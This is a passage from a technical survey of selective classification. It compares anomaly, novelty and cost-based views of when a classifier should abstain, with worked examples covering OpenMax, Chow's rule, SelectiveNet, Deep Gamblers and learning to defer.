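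This is only one object, its p-value was close to the cutoff, and the comparison group had only 60 spectra. At a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, the full system caught five of the eleven blazar spectra. The detection is also only partly a success for the anomaly view, because Sasli and colleagues trained the combining model on labelled examples of rare objects. The simple distance to the predicted class would have missed this blazar, because its embedding lay well inside the usual radius for cataclysmic variables.

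The results for all 289 spectra are stronger evidence. The first three rows below use averages of scores computed without training on rare objects. All the counts are at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Scores | AUROC, rare against ordinary | Rare spectra caught |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty (softmax response, entropy and two others) | 0.72 | 22 |
| Density | 0.88 | 80 |
| Distance | 0.88 | 86 |
| All sixteen, in a trained combination | 0.95 | 99 |
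| The same, with outlier exposure | not given | 238 |

Distance scores detected almost four times as many rare objects as the classifier's own uncertainty did. The ensemble's mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty, did better than the softmax response but reached an AUROC of only about 0.78. Energy, which Sasli and colleagues count as an uncertainty score, had the lowest AUROC of the sixteen scores, at 0.68.

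Even so, distance alone missed 70% of the rare spectra, and the jump to 238 came from outlier exposure. The researchers tested each detector only on spectra it had not trained on, but they divided the rare spectra into stratified groups, so the detector had probably trained on other members of the same rare classes. It would not have that advantage with a kind of event that nobody has seen before. The AUROC of the trained combination varies within the paper, from 0.95 to 0.998, so the counts are safer to compare.

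For ordinary errors, though, confidence was the better signal. ASTRANet misclassified 456 of 3,396 test spectra from the seven known classes. Its confidence separated these errors from the correct answers with an AUROC of 0.895, against 0.830 for the combined anomaly score. Declining the least confident tenth of the spectra raised accuracy on the rest from 86.6% to 91.2%. Sasli and colleagues therefore use both signals. Their system answers when the anomaly score is low and confidence is high, passes the spectrum to a person when confidence is low, and raises an alert when the anomaly score is high, whatever the confidence.

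The two signals overlap more than the paper suggests. It describes them as catching largely separate groups, since 72% of the spectra declined for low confidence had anomaly scores below the alert threshold. But that threshold was the 95th percentile, so if the signals were unrelated, about 95% of those spectra would have scored below it.

### When foreign data look more likely

Researchers found problems with the original version of the anomaly view, in which a classifier declines low-density inputs, once they had generative models good enough to test it on images. Nalisnick and colleagues used Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow turns an image into a simple random vector through reversible steps, which lets researchers calculate the image's density exactly. They expressed this density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

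| Glow trained on | Test images from the same set | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |

Both models gave images from a different dataset a higher density than images from the dataset they were trained on. The gap of 1.075 bits in the second row is per dimension, and each image has 3,072 dimensions, so a typical house number got a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A system that abstained on low density would have declined the CIFAR-10 images before the house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in two other kinds of generative model, but a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density.

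This can happen even when a model has learned its training distribution correctly. Suppose the training data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Foreign data with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1 all sit near the peak, where the density is highest, so their average log-density is −0.92, against −1.42 for the training data. A model of the narrow data would give the wider data a lower average log-density than the narrow data. Nalisnick and colleagues explain their results in a similar way, using the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) also connects the effect to foreign data that are "simpler" than the training set.

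An input can have high density and still be unlike typical samples, because a region's probability is its density multiplied by its volume, and in many dimensions there is hardly any volume near the peak. A standard Gaussian in d dimensions has its peak at the mean, but almost all samples lie at a distance of about √d from it, which is about 55 for 3,072 dimensions. The density at the mean is e¹⁵³⁶ times higher than at that distance, yet samples practically never fall near the mean. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image, which has the highest density of any image although no sample looks like it. Information theorists call the region where the samples do fall the typical set.

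The 2019 paper proposes declining inputs outside this set, including those whose density is too high. For a batch of M inputs, the test computes

ε̂ = |(1/M) Σₘ (−log p(xₘ)) − H|

where H is the average of −log p over the training data. It compares ε̂ with the values for batches of held-out normal examples. Glow's training average on CIFAR-10 was 3.386 bits per dimension. New CIFAR-10 images differ from this by 0.08 on average and house numbers by 1.00, so the test can flag the house numbers.

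The test only partly fixes the problem. It cannot detect foreign data whose densities match those of the training data, and a Glow model trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, gave CIFAR images only modestly higher likelihoods than ImageNet images. Averaging over a batch makes small differences visible, but a clinic has to decide about one photograph at a time. Nalisnick and colleagues also report that success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically with the kind of generative model.

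Other researchers tried to correct the likelihood itself. Ren and colleagues (2019) divided it by the likelihood under a second model, trained on perturbed data to capture only the background, so that the ratio should reflect the object. The result depends on how well the perturbation imitates the background. Choi and colleagues (2019) trained several generative models and penalised inputs on which their likelihoods disagreed, which multiplies the compute needed for training. According to the 2019 typicality paper, there is no rigorous argument for why the penalised score should measure fit to the training data.

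None of these replies has settled the matter. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* concluded in 2021 that the problem might be fundamental, and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) tries to reduce it. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports that newer methods examine a generative model's internal representations, or the path along which a diffusion model turns an image into noise, rather than the likelihood of the raw data.

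Distance scores like ASTRANet's also avoid pixel densities, so the results on house numbers are not direct evidence against them, but the same geometry can still mislead them. ASTRANet's embeddings have 192 dimensions. If the embeddings of one class followed a Gaussian, nearly all of them would lie at a Mahalanobis distance of about 14 from the class mean. A foreign input that landed exactly on the mean would get a distance of zero, the most normal score possible, even though members of the class almost never occur there.

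## The novelty view: abstain when the input belongs to no known class

On the novelty view, a classifier should abstain when an input's true class is missing from its list of classes. The list is nearly always incomplete, because developers can train only on classes they have examples of. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a program that looks for a single species of fish and has to reject everything else. Supporters of this view see an unknown class as something to recognise and eventually learn, whereas an anomaly detector may discard it as noise.

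Novelty and anomaly can occur separately. An anomaly detector would flag a rare breed of cat, but a classifier of cats and dogs should still answer, because the animal is a cat. An input from a new class may look ordinary, as when a classifier sees a skin disease it wasn't trained on that closely resembles a mole. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) call the relevant property semantic novelty and distinguish it from changes in low-level image features and from the model's uncertainty.

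Novelty also depends on the list of classes. A photograph of an unfamiliar breed of dog is novel to a classifier of breeds but not to one that only separates dogs from cats, so no detector can recognise novelty from the image alone.

The best argument for the view is that declining a truly novel input never loses a right answer, because every label the classifier could give it is wrong. In the skin clinic, a perfect novelty detector would decline 20 images and remove 20 errors. The classifier would still make 55 errors on the other 980 images. The error rate would fall from 7.5% to 5.6%, but the clinic would still need another way to handle ambiguous moles.

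### Open-set recognition and open-space risk

Scheirer and colleagues gave the problem its first formal definition, under the name open-set recognition. Some classes appear only after training, and the system has to label the known classes correctly while rejecting the rest. They measure how incomplete the list is by its openness:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

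The target classes are those the system has to identify, and the testing classes are all those that appear in use. If a clinic's classifier is trained on two classes and one unknown disease appears in use, the openness is 1 − √(4/5), or about 0.11. With ten unknown diseases, it would be about 0.47.

Ordinary classifiers handle novel inputs poorly because they assign a label to every possible input. A linear support vector machine, for example, separates two classes with a flat boundary and gives everything on one side the same label, however far it is from any training example. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, point out that a confidence threshold doesn't solve the problem, because confidence rises with distance from the boundary, much as it does in ReLU networks. With a threshold, the classifier declines ambiguous inputs near the boundary but still labels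 those in an unlimited region beyond them.

Scheirer and colleagues call the space far from known data open space. Their open-space risk measures how much of it a classifier claims for a known class:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the system recognises the class and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space, and S is a large ball that contains both O and the training examples of the class. Suppose S has an area of 100 and the known melanomas occupy an area of 4. If a straight boundary assigns half of S to melanoma, 46 of that area of 50 is open space, so the risk is 46/50 = 0.92. If a tighter rule assigns only an area of 5 around the same melanomas, the risk is 1/5 = 0.2.

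A system could keep this risk low by recognising almost nothing, so the full objective also includes the error on the training data, R_E:

minimise R_O(f) + λ R_E(f)

The constant λ sets how much the training error counts. Scheirer and colleagues' method, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first, so the system accepts only the slab between them. This removes a lot of open space, but Mahdavi and Carvalho object that it still doesn't bound each class's region.

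The definition does not specify which space to measure distance in or how far counts as "far". It also does not account for new classes that fall among the known ones, such as a disease that looks like a mole. A method can therefore keep open-space risk low and still fail on the new classes that most resemble the known ones.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, applied the idea to neural networks with OpenMax, a replacement for softmax that has an extra output for "unknown". OpenMax measures distance between lists of logits, which they call activation vectors. They reason that an image of one class also raises the logits for related classes. A photograph of a hammerhead shark, for example, also raises the logits for other sharks, whales and large fish, so a picture that raises only the hammerhead logit is suspicious.

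Developers prepare OpenMax from an already trained network in three steps:

1. For each class j, average the activation vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly. This gives the class mean μⱼ.
2. Measure the distance from each of those images to μⱼ, and keep the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to those distances. This gives a function Fⱼ(d) that is close to 0 at ordinary distances and approaches 1 at distances beyond almost anything in training.

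The choice of curve comes from extreme-value theory. Mahdavi and Carvalho explain that if the largest value in a growing sample settles into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families, including the Weibull. Developers can therefore model the edge of a class without knowing the distribution of the whole class.

For a new image, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and reduces the logits of the top α classes, where α was 10 in the experiments. The class in place i keeps the share

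ωᵢ = 1 − ((α − i)/α) Fᵢ(dᵢ)

where dᵢ is the image's distance from that class's mean. (The paper's pseudocode prints the complement of F, but its text describes the version given here.) Whatever OpenMax takes from the known classes becomes the logit of the unknown class:

v̂₀ = Σᵢ vᵢ (1 − ωᵢ)

It then applies softmax to all the revised logits, including v̂₀. The system abstains if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

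In a network with three classes, logits of 6, 3 and 1, and α = 3, ordinary softmax gives the top class a probability of 95%. If the image is far from the means of the top two classes, with F = 0.9 for both, those classes keep 40% and 70% of their logits. The revised logits are 2.4, 2.1 and 1, and the 4.5 removed becomes the unknown class's logit. Softmax now gives "unknown" 80% and the former top class 10%, so the system abstains. If F were 0.1 for both, the top class would still have 92%.

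Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images, using a network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. Of the images, 50,000 showed known classes, 15,000 showed classes absent from training, and 15,000 were fooling images, which look meaningless to people but were built to get a confident label from a network. OpenMax handled 9,847 more images correctly than the plain network did. But adding a well-chosen threshold on the softmax response improved the plain network by about 6,400 images, so OpenMax's gain over thresholding was 3,450 images, or 4.3% of the total. Its advantage on natural images of new classes may be smaller still, because half of the images it was supposed to reject were fooling images, which it was particularly good at rejecting.

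They also proved that OpenMax limits open-space risk, measured among activation vectors. But they acknowledged that it is unlikely to reject an unknown class that differs only slightly from a known one, such as another type of shark, so OpenMax still includes a confidence threshold.

### Is a better classifier enough?

Vaze and colleagues asked whether open-set recognition needs special methods. They trained three kinds of open-set system on some classes from standard image benchmarks and held others back as unknown. The systems' accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with their AUROC for separating known from unknown images. Across different kinds of network on ImageNet, the correlation was weaker, at 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones, but within one family of networks it was at least 0.99.

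They then improved an ordinary classifier using standard training techniques, and used the largest logit as the score instead of the softmax response. They argue that this helps because a network tends to produce smaller features, and so smaller logits, for unfamiliar images, and softmax removes most of that information. These are some of their results on TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

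| Training | Score | Accuracy on known classes (%) | AUROC, known against unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs | Softmax response | 64.3 | 0.689 |
| 100 epochs | Largest logit | 64.3 | 0.696 |
| 200 epochs, better learning-rate schedule | Largest logit | 77.7 | 0.748 |
| 600 epochs, more varied images, warmup | Largest logit | 82.5 | 0.784 |
| The same, with label smoothing | Largest logit | 84.2 | 0.830 |
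| The same, as an ensemble of five | Largest logit | 85.3 | 0.840 |

Earlier papers had reported an AUROC of only 0.577 for the ordinary classifier, largely because it had been trained for just 30 epochs. Much of the apparent progress in open-set recognition was therefore measured against a weak baseline. When Vaze and colleagues applied the same improved training to a leading specialised method, its average AUROC over six benchmarks differed from the ordinary classifier's by 0.03 percentage points.

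Accuracy is probably only part of the cause. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully certain, added 1.7 points of accuracy but 4.6 points of AUROC. Vaze and colleagues also found the trend less clear at very high accuracies.

Even when ordinary classifiers match specialised methods, both are far from reliable. Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to test semantic novelty properly, and sorted its unknown classes by similarity to the known ones. For birds, they judged similarity by labelled attributes such as bill shape and breast colour. The ordinary classifier's AUROC was 0.883 for the easier unknown species and 0.793 for the harder ones, which are more similar to known species. On ImageNet the figures were 0.787 and 0.728, and the specialised method scored only about 0.01 higher. An AUROC of 0.728 means that when a known image is paired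 with an unknown one, the classifier wrongly gives the known image the lower score about 27% of the time.

The similarity of the unknown classes to the known ones mattered much more than their number. On ImageNet, going from 1,000 to 10,000 unknown classes lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points, while switching to more similar classes lowered it by 5 to 6. Openness, which depends only on the number of classes, is therefore a poor guide to how hard a problem is.

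The ASTRANet results give a further reason for caution. The classifier was 87% accurate on its known classes, but energy was the weakest of its sixteen scores at detecting rare classes, and energy is closely related to the largest logit. Sasli and colleagues did not test whether a more accurate classifier would do better, so their result does not contradict the correlation.

### What happens to a declined input

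Bendale and Boult suggest that people label the declined images so that the system can learn the new classes. In practice, developers would first group similar inputs, since naming a group takes less time than naming each member, and then add each named group as a class. Adding a class is easy if the classifier picks the class with the nearest mean, because the new class only needs a mean of its own. A softmax network needs a new output and more training, which can worsen its performance on the old classes (catastrophic forgetting).

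The declined inputs will also include many known cases. Suppose the skin clinic's detector had an AUROC of 0.88, about what Vaze and colleagues measured on the easier birds. If the scores of known and unknown images follow bell curves of equal width, the detector can catch 80% of the unknown images by declining 20% of the known ones. It would then decline 16 photographs of the new disease and 196 others. A rule that declines only 5% of the known images would decline 49 of them and catch about ten photographs of the disease, which someone would still have to recognize as belonging together.

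Hierarchical novelty detection gives a coarser answer, such as "a dog, breed unknown", instead of simply declining the input. Kibok Lee and colleagues proposed a version for photographs in 2018. Developers arrange the known classes in a tree, with beagles and foxhounds under dogs, and dogs and cats under mammals. The system works down the tree and stops where none of the branches fits.

The simplest way to choose a broader class is to add up the probabilities of the classes within it. If a classifier gives a photograph 35% for beagle, 30% for basset hound, 25% for foxhound and 10% for Siamese cat, no single breed is likely enough to accept, but "dog" totals 90%. However, a blurred photograph of a beagle could produce the same numbers. To distinguish an unknown breed from an unclear picture, the system needs a score for "none of these breeds" at each branch of the class hierarchy. Developers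 can train this score by treating some known breeds as new.

Coarser answers are more likely to be right but less informative, and "animal" may be no help. Their value depends on what someone would do with them. In the skin clinic, "a skin disease, but not a mole" could be enough to choose the right specialist. For a photograph that could be melanoma or a benign mole, the answer "mole or melanoma" adds no information.

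### Network devices from unfamiliar vendors

The list of classes is especially incomplete for devices on home networks, since new manufacturers keep appearing. Mahmood, Peddinti and colleagues (2026), in *What's on My Network?*, trained a language model to name a device's vendor from traces such as its network address prefix and the sites it contacts. The training data covered 2,015 vendors. They also tested a rule that made the system abstain when a device's embedding was too far from the centroid, or average embedding, of a vendor's devices. They set the threshold at 0.13, the mean distance for correctly identified devices plus one standard deviation. The system then answered 84.76% of cases, but its accuracy on those was only 0.44 percentage points higher than on all cases.

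The reported percentages fit a test of 210 devices with eight errors. The system would then have declined 32 devices, only two of which were errors. These counts are reconstructed, and elsewhere the paper gives a test set of 245 devices and a lower accuracy. There are several possible reasons for the small gain.

There were only eight errors in 210 cases, so even a perfect rejector could have raised accuracy by only 3.8 points. The first 32 devices declined by distance included two of those errors. A perfect ranking would have included all eight, and declining 32 devices at random would have included 1.2 on average, so distance barely tracked the errors.

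The threshold also guaranteed that the system would abstain on some cases it had right. If distances follow a bell curve, about 16% of correct cases lie more than one standard deviation above the mean, and the reconstructed figure is 30 out of 202, or 15%. Like fixing a false-alarm rate, setting the threshold this way does not control how many errors the system catches.

The misclassified devices probably did not look very unusual. In another test, Mahmood and colleagues found that the model often confused companies that share components or belong to the same supply chain. For example, it labelled devices attributed to the chip maker Espressif as products of Tuya. A device like this can look typical of the wrong vendor and lie close to that vendor's centroid.

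Finally, the model correctly named the vendor for 118 of 132 devices whose vendors were absent from its training data for this task. It could do so because it writes the vendor's name as text and can draw on what it learned before that training. A classifier with a fixed list of vendors would have been wrong on all 132, so abstaining would have lost no correct answers. With this model, a perfect novelty detector would have prevented 14 errors but also rejected 118 correct answers.

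## The abstention view: declining as a choice with a cost

Giving up 118 right vendor names to avoid 14 wrong ones is probably worthwhile if a wrong name leaves a vulnerable camera on the network and a declined device takes up a minute of a technician's time. It probably isn't if the name is only a label in an app. The abstention view starts from this comparison of consequences. Giving no answer is one of the system's possible actions, with its own cost, and the system should take whichever action has the lowest expected cost.

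The main argument for the view is that a classifier needs a threshold for declining, and the costs give a reason to set it at one point rather than another. A score for uncertainty, anomaly or novelty only ranks inputs, without showing where in the ranking to stop answering.

### Chow's rule

Suppose an error costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c. Let p_max(x) be the probability of the most likely class for input x. If the system answers, it should name that class, and it will be wrong with probability 1 − p_max(x). Since an error costs 1, this is also the expected cost of answering. Abstaining costs c whatever the true class is. The system should therefore abstain when

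1 − p_max(x) > c

The total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual inputs, so choosing the action with the lower expected cost for each input gives the lowest expected total that any rule using the same information can achieve. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) traces this analysis to Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970, and the rule is now named after Chow.

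With c = 0.1, the system answers only when its most likely class has a probability of at least 90%, and with c = 0.4 the threshold drops to 60%. If the system gives a photograph an 82% probability of being "benign", answering has an expected cost of 0.18, so it declines when c = 0.1 and answers when c = 0.4. With two classes, the most likely class always has a probability of at least 50%, so a system with c above 0.5 never abstains.

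In the invented skin clinic, suppose the system has the error rate for each group of photographs but no other information about the individual images.

| Images | Number | Cost of answering | Cost of declining, c = 0.1 | Cost of declining, c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 880 | 18 | 88 | 352 |
| Ambiguous | 70 | 28 | 7 | 28 |
| New camera | 30 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Disease absent from training | 20 | 20 | 2 | 8 |

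At c = 0.1, the system should answer only the ordinary photographs, for a total cost of 30 instead of 75. At c = 0.4, it should decline the unknown disease and answer the photographs from the new camera, while answering or declining the ambiguous ones costs the same. The total cost is then 63. Whether the 21 right answers on photographs from the new camera are worth keeping therefore depends on c, and can't be decided from the properties of the photographs alone.

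Costs in other units work the same way. Hendrickx and colleagues write C_c, C_r and C_e for the costs of a correct prediction, a rejection and an error. The threshold c is then (C_r − C_c)/(C_e − C_c). If an error costs 500, reviewing a rejected case costs 50 and a correct prediction costs nothing, c is 0.1.

Errors may also differ in cost, and then the top probability isn't enough to decide whether to abstain. Suppose a missed melanoma costs 10, a false alarm costs 1 and abstaining costs 0.4. If a photograph has an 18% probability of melanoma, answering "benign" has an expected cost of 1.8 and answering "melanoma" 0.82, so the system should abstain. If the probability is 70%, answering "melanoma" has an expected cost of 0.3, so the system should give that answer. No threshold on the softmax response could make the system decline the first photograph, where it is 82% sure, and answer the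 second, where it is 70% sure.

### Fixing the coverage or the error rate instead

Many organisations can't put a number on c. A clinic may know only how many photographs its dermatologists can read in a day, or what error rate its regulator allows. *SelectiveNet*, which builds on a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener, gives two definitions of the best abstaining system that do without c. With φ for coverage and R for selective risk, they are

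minimise R subject to φ ≥ φ₀  
maximise φ subject to R ≤ r*

where φ₀ is the required coverage and r* the permitted risk. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) takes the second route. It starts from an already trained classifier and a chosen r*, and builds a rule for declining that should meet r* with high probability. (How far such promises hold is a separate question.)

If the true class probabilities were available and all errors were equally serious, both forms and Chow's rule would rank inputs by p_max and differ only in where they stop answering, though that difference can be large. If a clinic required 90% coverage, the system would answer the 880 ordinary photographs and 20 from the new camera, with 24 expected errors, or 2.7%. If the clinic instead permitted a 5% error rate, the system could answer the 880 ordinary photographs, all 30 from the new camera and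 52 of the ambiguous ones. It would get 40% of those 52 wrong, but the many easy photographs would keep the overall error rate just under 5%.

Chow's rule with c = 0.1 would decline all 52 of those. It limits the chance of error on each answered case, whereas a permitted risk limits only the average. By setting the limit at 5%, the second clinic has in effect treated a declined photograph as 0.4 times as bad as an error, perhaps without meaning to. However, the constrained forms need only a good ranking and some held-out examples, while Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities.

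### Learned rejectors

So far the rejector has been a threshold on the classifier's own probabilities. Mao reports that Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argued in 2016 that this is generally suboptimal unless the classifier is the best possible one. Suppose a classifier looks only at a mole's diameter, calls anything over 6 mm melanoma, and is more confident the further the diameter is from 6 mm. If most of its errors are on moles under 2 mm, a confidence threshold can decline those only after declining everything between 2 and 10 mm. A separate rejector could learn to decline just the moles under 2 mm.

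Cortes and her co-authors therefore train two functions together, a predictor h and a rejector r, where the system abstains if r(x) ≤ 0. The loss on an example with true label y is

1 if r(x) > 0 and h(x) ≠ y  
c if r(x) ≤ 0  
0 otherwise

This is the same cost as in Chow's rule, but developers can't train a network on it directly. Training lowers the loss through small adjustments, and this loss stays flat until a decision flips, then jumps. Developers need a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the true cost. Cortes and her co-authors found consistent surrogates for two classes. A 2019 attempt to extend them to more classes left the problem open, and Mao's thesis solves it. Some of Mao's losses also let developers train the predictor in the ordinary way and add the rejector later.

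SelectiveNet starts from a required coverage instead of a cost. Its loss has two main parts:

selective risk + λ max(0, φ₀ − φ)²

The second part penalises the network for answering too little. With λ = 32, as in the experiments, a network that should answer 80% of the training images but answers only 75% gets a penalty of 0.08. The researchers compare this to an exam in which students may pick five questions out of ten. A student who prepares only the five easiest topics should do better than one who has to prepare all ten. The method needs a separate training run for each coverage. The coverage also drifts on new data. For example, a network trained to answer 75% of CIFAR-10 images answered about 80% of the test set. Developers can correct this by setting a threshold on held-out images, which don't need labels.

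Deep Gamblers avoids the repeated training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat classification as a bet on a horse race. The network divides one unit of money among m classes and a reserve. A bet on the right class pays o times the stake, the other bets are lost, and the gambler keeps the reserve. If p̂_y is the stake on the true class and p̂_{m+1} the reserve, the network learns to maximise the average of

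log(o · p̂_y + p̂_{m+1})

The reserve then serves as the score for abstaining, and a high value means doubt. Suppose there are two classes and o = 1.5. A gambler who gives the favourite a 90% chance should stake 0.7 and keep 0.3. At 70% the best stake is 0.1, and at two thirds or less the gambler should keep everything. In general, betting pays only if the top probability exceeds 1/o, so o sets the penalty for abstaining much as c does.

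The payoff o must lie between 1 and m. Below 1, even a certain win loses money, so the network should never bet. Above m, spreading the money evenly over all the classes guarantees a profit, so the network should never hold anything back. Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, derive the same limits and add that the best bet may not be unique when o equals 1 or m. Training can still fail within these limits. On CIFAR-10, networks with o below 6.3 sometimes learned to abstain on everything, so Liu and colleagues first trained them for 100 epochs with the ordinary loss.

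Both methods looked better than a threshold on softmax response. These are percentage error rates on CIFAR-10, all from the same type of network. Liu and colleagues took the first two columns from SelectiveNet's experiments.

| Coverage | Softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.12 |
| 95% | 4.55 | 4.16 | 3.49 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
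| 70% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

### A better rejector or a better classifier?

These comparisons change the classifier as well as the rejector, because training a network with a special loss alters both. In *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022), Feng and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping the specially trained networks but ranking inputs by softmax response instead of the learned scores. They concluded that the gains came from training a classifier that generalises better, not from the proposed ways of selecting inputs.

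The Deep Gamblers results already suggested this. In the table above, Deep Gamblers has fewer errors even at 100% coverage, where nothing is rejected, and the same holds on a set of cat and dog photographs (2.93% against 3.58%). Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates the comparison. They write that the learned rejection score is not the core of their method, and credit the loss with giving the network a better internal representation. The mathematics of the two-class example supports their point about the score. The ideal reserve there is o(1 − p_max)/(o − 1) until it reaches 1, so it ranks inputs just as p_max does and adds no information. SelectiveNet's table doesn't allow the same comparison at 100% coverage, because its networks were trained for coverages of 70% to 95% and the figure for 100% presumably belongs to the ordinary network.

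Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though. On house numbers, Deep Gamblers was no more accurate than the ordinary network at full coverage, with an error rate of 3.24% against 3.21%. At 90% coverage, however, its error rate was 0.76% against 0.89%, so its ranking must have been better. This is compatible with the critique if the special loss improves the class probabilities, because the softmax response then improves too. Rabanser and Papernot describe this mechanism in general terms: a classifier whose probabilities are closer to the true ones makes fewer avoidable errors, and its softmax response also tends to rank the remaining errors better.

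The developers of the criticised methods don't seem to have published a direct reply. The nearest thing to an independent check is *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), which also replaces the learned score with softmax response, in SelectiveNet and in another integrated method, self-adaptive training. In one set of its results, at coverages from 85% to 99%, the replacement changed the figures by at most 0.019, some up and some down, and each figure had a margin of about 0.015. The learned scores therefore added little there, but softmax response was not clearly better.

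*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* objects to a different part of the critique. It argues that softmax-based scores depend on the scale of the logits, and proposes scores based on margins between the raw logits instead. Even if that is right, these scores still come from the classifier's ordinary outputs, so the objection is not an argument for the learned rejector.

More recent successes don't settle the dispute because they lack a comparison with a plain threshold. Butt and colleagues applied a reserve output to 266,170 reports about medical devices from the US Food and Drug Administration. Declining 10% of the reports cut the error rate by 48%, and declining about 30% made the remaining answers almost perfect. But these gains are measured against a system that never abstains, and a plain threshold might have achieved much of the same improvement. Butt and colleagues also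 attribute the effect to epistemic uncertainty, although the declined points in their toy example lie along the boundaries between classes, where at least some of the uncertainty is likely to be aleatoric.

The argument of Cortes and her co-authors still applies when the classifier is too limited to produce good probabilities, like the one that uses only a mole's diameter. Large image networks are much more flexible, which may be why a separate rejector helps them so little. Developers using such a network should probably improve the classifier first and compare any learned rejector with the same network's softmax response.

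### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same cost c to every declined case. That makes sense if declining means discarding a blurred scan, but if the case goes to a person, the cost depends on how likely that person is to classify it correctly.

Suppose a model correctly estimates that it has a 70% chance of being right on each of two cases. An expert is right 95% of the time on cases like the first and 60% of the time on cases like the second. Chow's rule treats the two cases the same, declining both when c = 0.1 and answering both when c = 0.4. A rule that compares the model's accuracy with the expert's hands only the first case to the expert.

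| Policy | Expected errors, case 1 | Expected errors, case 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers both | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Expert answers both | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Expert answers only the first | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

If the expert's fee is equivalent to 0.1 of an error, passing on the first case costs 0.15. Passing remains worthwhile until the fee exceeds 0.25.

Learning to defer is the name for training a system to make this comparison. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, state the standard version for several experts, any of which may be a model or a person. Consulting expert j on an input x with true label y costs

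cⱼ(x, y) = loss from the expert's answer + βⱼ

where βⱼ is a known fee. The best policy sends each input to the expert with the lowest expected cost. As Mao points out, abstention is the special case with a single expert and a constant cost.

The system has to estimate these costs from past cases for which it has both the correct label and each expert's answer. Here too the true loss jumps, so developers use a surrogate. In the common one, a network, the router, gives each expert a score, softmax turns the scores into shares qⱼ, and the loss is

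Σⱼ (C₀ − cⱼ) × (−log qⱼ)

where C₀ is an upper limit on the cost. Cheaper experts get larger weights, and the loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to the average weights. In the example above, with C₀ = 1 and no fees, the weights for the first case are 0.95 for the expert and 0.70 for the model, so the ideal shares are 58% and 42%, and the case goes to the expert. For the second case the weights are 0.60 and 0.70, and the model keeps it.

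Montreuil and colleagues prove that this surrogate is consistent. If its average value is within u of the minimum, the average cost of the decisions is within 2√(C₀u) of the best possible. The bound is loose. With C₀ = 1, a u of 0.01 guarantees only that the average cost is within 0.2 of the best possible, and reducing that gap to 0.02 requires a u of 0.0001.

Consistency also assumes a router with unlimited flexibility and data. Real routers trained with such losses can underfit, failing to learn even the pattern in their training data. One likely reason is that the targets are so flat. If a missed melanoma costs 10, C₀ has to be at least 10, and the first case's cost gap of 0.25 then gives ideal shares of 50.6% and 49.4%, which are hard to tell apart in noisy data. Mao describes another gap in the theory, which Mozannar and colleagues demonstrated in 2023. Two popular surrogates can miss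 a perfect division of labour between model and expert even when the chosen kind of network could represent it. Mao's two-stage losses don't have this defect when the cost is constant.

The 2026 work by Montreuil and colleagues extends deferral to include choosing what information to buy for the expert. A clinic might send a dermatologist the photograph alone, or pay for a magnified image as well. The obvious approach of multiplying a surrogate for choosing the expert by one for choosing the information can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the first expert costs 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, and the second costs 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert with nothing extra. Yet with one common type of surrogate, the product gives each expert a score of twice the square root of its two costs multiplied together. The first expert scores 0.60 and the second 0.40,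 so the system picks the second because of the 0.90 option, which nobody would use.

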